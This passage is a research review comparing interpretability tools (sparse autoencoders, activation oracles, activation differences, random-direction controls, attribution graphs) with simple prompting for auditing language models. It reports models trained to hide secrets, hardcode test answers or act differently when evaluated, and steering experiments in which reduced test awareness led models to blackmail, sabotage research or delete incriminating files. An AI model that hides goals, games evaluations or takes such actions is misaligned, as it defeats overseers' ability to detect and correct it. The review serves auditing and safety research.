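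A tool can also distract the agent using it. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Agents with Petri's conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They still did better on the four versions of a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, finding the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for agents with chat alone. But on a model that withholds information to protect animals, they succeeded in only 37 runs, against 60 with chat alone. An auditor who ran separate investigations with Petri's conversations and with chat alone might have kept the benefit without the loss.

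Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. On a model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, the SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is an excellent clue for anyone who already knows the behaviour, but the agents asked some general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hardcoding. Black-box evidence can also be misread. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was exactly the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

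Because of this gap, researchers will tend to overrate a tool if they judge it by whether its output is relevant to a known behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, so their results with a small auditor may understate how useful the white-box tools are.

### When the model's explanations are missing or false

The usual argument for white-box tools is that a model's statements about itself may be false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument. It finetuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models learned to explain the real rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong attributes. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, with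 or without the output of one tool.

They also proved a limit on what a tool can contribute:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond what the ten examples, any explanation and the new case already provide. If the decision can already be worked out from these, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. For a gain of 5 percentage points, I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

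When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each attribute raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which follows a decision through a model's internal steps) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the sensitivity scores reflected which attributes determined the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which attributes and values were in the prompt.

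So white-box access can help with a model that gives no explanation, but SAEs were the wrong way to use it here. Damage to the models may partly explain this result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the models that give no explanation. These models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. After Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. They found no comparable link for the other tools.

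### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

The strongest evidence for looking inside models comes from a method much simpler than an SAE. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after finetuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the finetuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

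δ = average of (activation after finetuning − activation before).

They then converted δ into words with a method similar to the logit lens, and used δ to steer the finetuned model. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and steering made the model bring up high-risk investing in unrelated answers.

The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. Across 33 finetuned models, they compared it with an agent that could only chat. Both agents could question the original model as well as the finetuned one.

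| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad purpose | Found most of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did far better without asking any questions than the chat-only agent did with fifty. The main exception was the Taboo models, where the chat-only agent did very well because these versions' replies openly discussed the game.

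The method clearly beat plain chat, but Minder and colleagues didn't compare it with a prompt writer or with the black-box methods that had worked best on secrets, such as writing the start of the model's answer. It also requires the model from before the finetuning, which its developer will have but an outside auditor may not. Since the method is mainly a subtraction, its success isn't evidence for SAEs and, if anything, gives them another simple baseline to beat.

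### Activation oracles and their baselines

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one by finetuning a copy of the model that it will examine. The oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

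h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle learns three tasks from about a million examples. It answers questions about the instructions a model was following, answers yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predicts the words that came just before or after the activations it sees. Although none of the training activations come from a finetuned model, an auditor can give the oracle activations from one and ask what the secret word is.

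The oracle beat every earlier white-box method on all three kinds of secret. It found 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds. On the encoded instructions, it did worse than writing the start of the model's answer for it, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a fourth test, on models trained to give bad advice, the oracle performed about the same as activation differences, and both did slightly better than black-box approaches.

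Training the oracle takes only about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with eight billion parameters, and it needs less tuning for each task than competing methods. But it often guesses when it lacks the information to answer, and it doesn't show its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simple prompting works well for detecting made-up facts, a practical problem outside auditing games.

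*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, in which case a language model that reads the text would do just as well. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. On open models, it correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, against about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle therefore extracted some information that wasn't in the text, though not much. On these four tests, activation oracles are roughly tied with the best black-box methods.

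### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues presented their result mainly as a warning about model organisms. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can do better on them by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. They tested this by replacing the finetuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

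Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents identified more than the broad subject on average. Cywiński and colleagues had run into the same problem in an earlier draft, where they hadn't mixed in unrelated conversations and white-box methods had looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models.

Later results suggest that there is no such simple fix. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with about one billion parameters, using three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often. How easily white-box tools could detect it still varied widely. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk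 harder to detect in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Two other changes had a more consistent effect. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers worked them into a model's normal post-training instead of adding them afterwards. They were harder still when a second model of a different design learned the quirk only from the first model's answers. Activation oracles identified 41.1% of quirks in directly trained models but only 16.3% in models that learned them second-hand. SAEs produced so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. They didn't compare the tools with an agent that could question the models freely, so the drop doesn't show that prompting would have worked better.

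Wang and colleagues went further and advised against mixing in chat data without a particular reason. In all six of their comparisons, the added data made the models' written reasoning less natural because the models picked up its style. They recommended training on pairs of better and worse answers, then averaging the resulting weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage.

To compare training methods, they used a range of them to give models one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses to Asian patients. They then audited the 163 models that had acquired their bias. An agent had 15 turns to find the bias, and each use of a white-box tool used up two turns. On the models with a racial bias, SAEs, steering towards honesty and a relative of the logit lens all improved on prompting alone. On those with an age bias, steering made the agent's descriptions worse.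 Prompting alone did well on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. This is some of the best evidence that SAEs can add to prompting in an audit, since the agent had to give up questions to use them, but the benefit depended on the bias.

Nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour in a model best matches how one would arise naturally. Until somebody does, a white-box method's success on narrowly trained models is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model in real use. Its failures on such models are more informative if the training made the behaviour unusually easy to detect from the model's internals, as it often seems to have done.

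### Behaviour that nobody planted

Some models hide information without researchers having trained them to do so for a study. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have learned the facts. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such topics and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain.

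The best methods were having the model continue plain text, filling its context with truthful answers to other questions, and finetuning it to be honest about unrelated matters. In ten attempts per question, one Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty finetuning and 73% after it. The two methods that need only prompting also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and other large models. Having the model write the user's messages, which had been very effective on planted secrets, did not help here.

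Casademunt and colleagues also tried an SAE. They kept words related to China out of the latents' labels so that the SAE couldn't merely serve to search text efficiently. A few latents seemed to add information, but most just reflected the words that activated them. The team found no evidence that SAEs reveal hidden facts and left SAEs out of the main comparison. They got better results using linear probes to detect false answers. Asking the censored model to judge an answer as if another model had written it was the most accurate simple method, but probes were nearly as accurate on one of the two models and used much less compute.

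*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on natural behaviour, and the lead developer of activation oracles led the team. A language model agent searched real conversations for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

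They turned these experiments into a prediction task. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use SAEs, activation oracles or a *natural-language autoencoder*, a model that describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model had spent a night improving each tool's prompts and settings, so it can't be due to a weak auditor this time.

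The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases, and in the others the predictor had to guess it from the conversation. The task doesn't cover behaviour that a model conceals, where a conversation reveals less and white-box tools could help more.

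## Random directions and untrained dictionaries as controls

A random control is a copy of the method with the learned part replaced by a random one. Researchers use it to test whether the learning contributes to the result, whereas prompts, linear probes and LLM summaries are alternatives that someone could use instead of an SAE. If the copy does about as well as the original, the result must come from something other than the learning, such as the rest of the pipeline or the number of latents.

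A latent that steers better than every random direction may still lose badly to a prompt, and latents did lose to prompts on AxBench. A method could also beat every rival but only match a randomized copy of itself, in which case people should keep using it but skip the training. Movva and colleagues ran a test similar to this comparison with a randomized copy when they removed only the SAE from HypotheSAEs, but they replaced the latents with other features of the text rather than random ones.

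Controls like these are older than SAEs. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and random networks as a sanity check. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which give every word a random label to see how much a probe can memorise.

### What researchers can make random

| Random part | What researchers do | What they compare | How the control can mislead |
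|---|---|---|---|
| A direction | Add a random direction of equal size to the activations | How often the model's behaviour changes | The direction is too weak, too strong or of a kind that hardly affects the model |
| A dictionary | Train an SAE but keep its latents' directions, or its encoder, at random starting values | Scores for reconstruction, labels, detection and editing | The parts that can still learn make up for the frozen ones |
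| The model under study | Train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights | The same scores | The text has structure of its own, which survives in a random network |

For steering, suppose that v is the learned direction. The researcher draws one random number per dimension from a normal distribution, which gives a direction r, and rescales it to the length of v:

r′ = r × ‖v‖ / ‖r‖

They add r′ at the same layers and tokens as v, then run the same prompts and score the answers in the same way.

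r and v have to be the same length because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes, usually by garbling it. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, so r has a length of about √2304 = 48 before rescaling. If v has a length of 5, an unscaled r is almost ten times as long. The output may then be too garbled to contain the behaviour at all, and v will look special only because the control was too strong. A control that is too weak also makes v look better than it should.

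### How to read the result

Suppose the researcher tries N random directions, and b of them have at least as large an effect as the learned one. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N).

If the learned direction beats all 99 random ones, p = 1/100, because if it were just another random direction, each of the 100 would be equally likely to come first. This is the smallest p-value possible with 99 controls. With 19 controls the smallest is 0.05, with ten it is 0.09, and with one it is 0.5. Running more prompts measures each direction more precisely but doesn't lower these limits.

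A reader who repeated the experiment in *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* added a single random direction as a control. The original steering vector raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, and the random one raised it to 24. One control can't give a useful p-value, but the result suggests that a good part of such an increase could come from steering the model in any direction.

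The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. If a learned direction causes a behaviour in 8% of cases, p is 0.01 whether the best of 99 random directions causes it in 1% of cases or 7.9%. A researcher who tries 14 learned directions and reports the strongest should compare it with the strongest of 14 random ones rather than a typical one.

### Choosing the kind of direction

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/48, or 0.02. (It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) A direction drawn from a normal distribution is therefore nearly unrelated to any particular concept the model uses, which makes it an easy control to beat. Harder controls are available, and each suits a different question:

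- A direction from a normal distribution shows whether any push of this size would have the effect.
- A random latent from the same SAE shows whether any direction in the dictionary would.
- The difference in activations between two unrelated sentences shows whether any contrast between prompts would.

Someone who steers with the difference between two prompts needs to compare it with the differences between other pairs of prompts, because the result could come from a general property of such differences.

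### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied random controls to the SAE itself. They trained three versions that restrict either the encoder matrix E, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder matrix D, which holds the latents' directions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, D keeps its random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
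- In the *frozen encoder* version, E keeps its random starting values. The SAE learns only D and how strongly each latent must respond before it counts as active.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the latents' directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All versions were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, then scored on four measures, including explained variance, interpretability and probing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from texts that activate it, and another copy used the description to guess which of 100 new texts also activate it. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For probing, a probe had to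 detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most useful latent or from the best five.

The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing others. Some latent values for the word "Paris" are replaced with those from "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score is the average of the rate at which the targeted fact changes and the rate at which the other facts are preserved.

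These are the results for one popular design, BatchTopK, with about 160 latents active per token:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

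The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. Some of the restricted latents had abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but did poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score but did worse at probing.

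### How much the training adds

It is fairer to compare each test result with the control that randomises the part the test depends on. Probing depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control. It scored 0.638, against 0.721 for the trained SAE. Since guessing gives 0.5, random activation patterns achieved 0.138 of the trained SAE's 0.221 gain over guessing, or about 62%. Korznikov and colleagues give a plausible explanation for this high share, which is that a few of the tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

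Editing also depends on the latents' directions, because the decoder turns the altered values back into activations. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since it changes no targeted facts and preserves nearly all the others. The frozen decoder scores 0.554, so its improvement over doing nothing is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

The same arithmetic shows that the editing test was uninformative on the other models and layers. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. One restricted SAE on Llama failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, nearly the same as the working SAEs.

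The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained SAE where the editing test worked, but it is less random than it sounds. At the limit of 0.8, we can write a latent's direction as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is its random start and u is a direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, and d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. That is almost 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in this model, so each latent can lean a long way towards a useful concept.

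Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent coming within 0.8 of a given concept is practically zero, and infer that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions. But a latent may be useful without being that close to a concept. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part from 0.6 to about 0.31, editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so even a small amount of learning seems to help a lot.

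They also repeated the training three times with different random seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAE was significantly better. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the test may have been too weak to detect a difference in the remaining comparisons. So training improves SAEs on most of these comparisons, though by less than a reader would guess from an interpretability score of 0.90.

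Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* independently supports that reading. His audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, found that two of its measures fail at their usual settings. The others varied more when repeated on the same SAE, and distinguished less well between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. When a trained and a restricted SAE get the same score, the measure may be too noisy to tell them apart.

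### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each made by adding up about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and were set to use 20 at a time, so they could in principle have learned the list perfectly. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

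When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK recovered 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The SAEs missed rare concepts, which matters for anyone who wants to use them to discover rare and unexpected behaviour.

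The test is harsher than a real model in one respect, which is that its active directions interfere with each other more. In 100 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of 0.1, so 20 active ones add interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to the reading of any other. With 160 random directions active in 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be √160 / 48, or 0.26. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the problem was solvable when all directions were equally common. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK again came close to the trained one. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK was again the best of the four at recovery.

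Part of the explanation may be that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations well before they settle on good directions. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, but most latents at that point had barely moved from their random start. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that when training compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while dictionaries from two separate runs are hardly more alike than two random dictionaries.

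### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the model. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
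- the trained model with new random weights of similar size, either throughout or everywhere except in the parts that convert between words and numbers
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word, so that nothing in the activations corresponds to the text.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It then received texts with some words marked and used each latent's label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent.

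For the largest model, scores from the trained and random networks overlapped, while those from the version with noise were close to chance. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar too. In the smallest model, the random networks did noticeably worse than the trained one. That fits the early experiment by Bricken and colleagues, in which labels on a trained one-layer model scored clearly better than labels on a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

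It may seem odd that a network that has learned nothing should have latents with good labels. One possible reason is that the text already has the structure SAEs look for. Suppose the numbers that represent a word are a combination of a few items, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few items are active, and an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, so they may add some of this structure themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

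The latents from random networks were simpler, though. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent,

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on word t. A latent that responds only to "bank" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract ideas. In the random networks it mostly stayed lower, because latents responded to one word or a handful. A label such as "the word bank" is easy to write and easy to check, so it scores well however little the network has learned.

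According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought that the labelling procedure partly explained them. Heap and colleagues also limit their claim. They argue that a high average label score isn't evidence that SAEs capture something real in trained models, but they don't deny that SAEs do. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, sounded more damaging to SAEs than the current one.

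This is a serious problem for someone who uses SAEs to find out what a model learned to represent in training, because the same labels might have appeared without any training. It isn't necessarily a problem for discovery in text, since someone comparing two sets of headlines doesn't care whether a latent reflects the model or the headlines.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness

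Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also reports using random controls in an experiment where subtracting a direction for test awareness made the model misbehave.

The main test had 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Unsteered, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never took a misaligned action. The researchers tried 14 directions:

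- Four were SAE latents that had become more active on such scenarios during training, including one for fake or suspicious content.
- Six were other SAE latents, which the researchers had picked because they were active when the model mentioned a test, or pointed the same way as the prompt-based directions.
- Four came from pairs of short prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real".

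Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Most of the others led to misbehavior in 1% to 5% of scenarios or had no effect on misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

As a control, the researchers took ten random latents from the same SAE, scaled them to the same length as the chosen ones, and subtracted them instead. This also made the model mention tests less often, though by less, so some of the reduction seen with the chosen latents comes from disturbing the model in any way. But none of the ten caused any misaligned actions.

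This is a good control for the SAE latents, since it matches them in size and kind. But with only ten random latents, the smallest possible p-value for a single chosen latent is 1/11. The evidence is stronger if several chosen latents had an effect. If chosen and random latents were no different and five of the 20 caused misbehaviour, all five would be among the chosen ones only 1.6% of the time. With three instead of five, this would happen 10.5% of the time.

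The four directions from prompts had no such control. The researchers multiplied them all by the same constant without adjusting their lengths, so these directions may have steered the model more strongly or weakly than the latents did. The researchers also didn't test directions from pairs of unrelated prompts.

For the same reason, the experiment can't fairly rank SAE latents against plain steering vectors, although Nanda and colleagues reported that the best direction came from a pair of prompts. In a separate set of 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor, the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the steering vector contrasting fictional and real scenarios each stood out for causing several kinds of worrying behaviour. The strongest effects in these conversations were significantly larger than those of random latents. On this evidence, SAE latents are at best as good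 as plain steering vectors, which can be computed from two sentences with a subtraction.

The SAE also contributed to the discovery. The researchers compared the model early and late in this phase of training and found that latents for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those whose activation had grown most on the misalignment tests. But over the same period the model also remarked more often on being tested, so anyone reading its answers could have noticed the trend. A simpler technique that exaggerates the difference between two models' word predictions also pointed to test awareness, without an SAE.

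Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases out of 50) in a test about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that when Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.5, steering again reduced talk of tests but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua tentatively guesses that training had made the newer model less reliant on recognising a test as a reminder to behave well.

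### Unrelated sentences that changed behaviour

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute later ran the missing control on GLM-5, an open model. These details come from Gala Smith's AI-generated news summary *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, so they may be inaccurate. The team followed the method in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, steering at all layers at once, and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a scenario that gave it a motive and an opportunity.

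One of the control directions came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a direction for test awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf made the model write that it was in a test and refrain from blackmail.

This would have been hard to predict from the meaning of the sentences. It suggests that the difference between almost any two prompts can affect how a model behaves in such scenarios. A direction drawn from a normal distribution probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it has no particular relation to the differences that prompts produce.

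The result weakens the evidence from the four prompt-based directions in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since a direction made from a pair of sentences about books might have had the same effect on Claude. It doesn't overturn Anthropic's findings, which concern a different model and different scenarios, and the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of tests. The evidence from the SAE latents is stronger because random latents had no such effect. A comparison of steering strength alone would miss this advantage of SAEs.

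### Why beating random directions is not enough

A direction must have a larger effect than random directions to support a claim about what it represents. Even when it does, several other explanations remain. For example, the system card mentions that a direction might combine awareness of tests with good behaviour itself. Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse even if the model's view of its situation had no influence. Random directions can't rule this out as a control, because they wouldn't contain the same mixture. Anthropic thinks this explanation is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the latents refer to good or bad conduct.

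Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for it. It may have believed the situation was real, or it may just have stopped thinking about the consequences.

Researchers can address these doubts by studying a model whose behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) to its Python code only during evaluation. A steering vector then made the model leave them out during evaluation, as it would in deployment. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a loss of moral restraint can't explain the change.

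Another check is whether a direction matters without steering. Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the activity of the four latents that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. These latents therefore seem to explain a small part of the model's natural behaviour, although steering with them had a visible effect.

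Finally, none of these checks compares steering with the best simple alternative. If the aim is to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, researchers could instead write more realistic scenarios or adapt them from real conversations. Anthropic itself calls for more realistic tests. No one has tested whether steering with SAE latents reveals misbehaviour that better scenarios would miss.

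## New uses that still lack a comparison

In many of the best-known successes of SAEs and related methods, researchers showed that a method found something, and often checked the finding carefully, but didn't try another method on the same problem. How much this matters depends on what the researchers claim.

Some claims are about what happens inside a model, for example that it chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. Researchers test these claims by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Asking the model can't replace this test, because its account of its own workings may be wrong. Other claims are about usefulness, for example that SAEs are a good way to detect when a model is about to make something up. Changing activations can't settle these claims, because a simpler method might have worked equally well. Nanda and colleagues make a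 similar distinction between contributions to understanding and contributions to method, but a single paper often makes both kinds of claim.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Peng and colleagues' second positive example, after hypothesis generation, was Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with *attribution graphs*, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced. An attribution graph traces how a model gets from one particular prompt to its answer. The team builds it in five steps:

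1. They train a *transcoder*, a close relative of the SAE that predicts what certain layers of the model will compute from the activations they receive. The one for Claude had 30 million latents.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those layers. For each prompt, they add correction terms for whatever it gets wrong, and copy from the original model how information moves between tokens.
3. They calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output.
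4. They drop the weak contributions, then group and label the remaining latents by hand.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or add groups of latents, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, not Claude itself. Even then, the way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees some of the predicted effects on other latents, so they put most weight on changes in Claude's actual output. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes.

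### Adding 36 and 59

Given "36+59=", Claude answers 95. The graph contains two parallel paths. On one, latents for numbers roughly the size of the inputs lead to a latent for sums near 92. On the other, a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a latent for sums that end in 5. The two paths together give the right answer because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

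The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the same mechanism for citations as for plain sums.

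Asking Claude would not have revealed any of this. When the team asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the one. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

Besides prompting, a researcher could train one linear probe for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size, then change the activations along those directions. They could also run the probes over general text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to find the fault with punctuation, and see whether citations score unusually high. But somebody first has to think of splitting the sum this way, and that idea came from the graph. To find out how often graphs lead to ideas that simpler analyses don't, researchers would have to give the same unexplained behaviours to people with and without graphs.

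Lindsey and colleagues consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge a method's value, just as the discoveries made with a microscope show how useful it is. The analogy supports the comparison requirement more than it opposes it, because people came to value microscopes for showing them things they couldn't see without one. Zhong and colleagues did compare circuit tracing with other methods on one narrower task, predicting decisions that follow a hidden rule, and found that circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

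### Choosing a rhyme in advance

For the poem, the team gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected improvisation, in which Claude would write most of the line and only then look for a last word that rhymes and makes sense. The graph suggested a plan instead:

1. At the word "it", latents for words with a similar ending are active.
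2. These activate latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" latents activate others that typically precede a comparison, which makes the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, they activate latents that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

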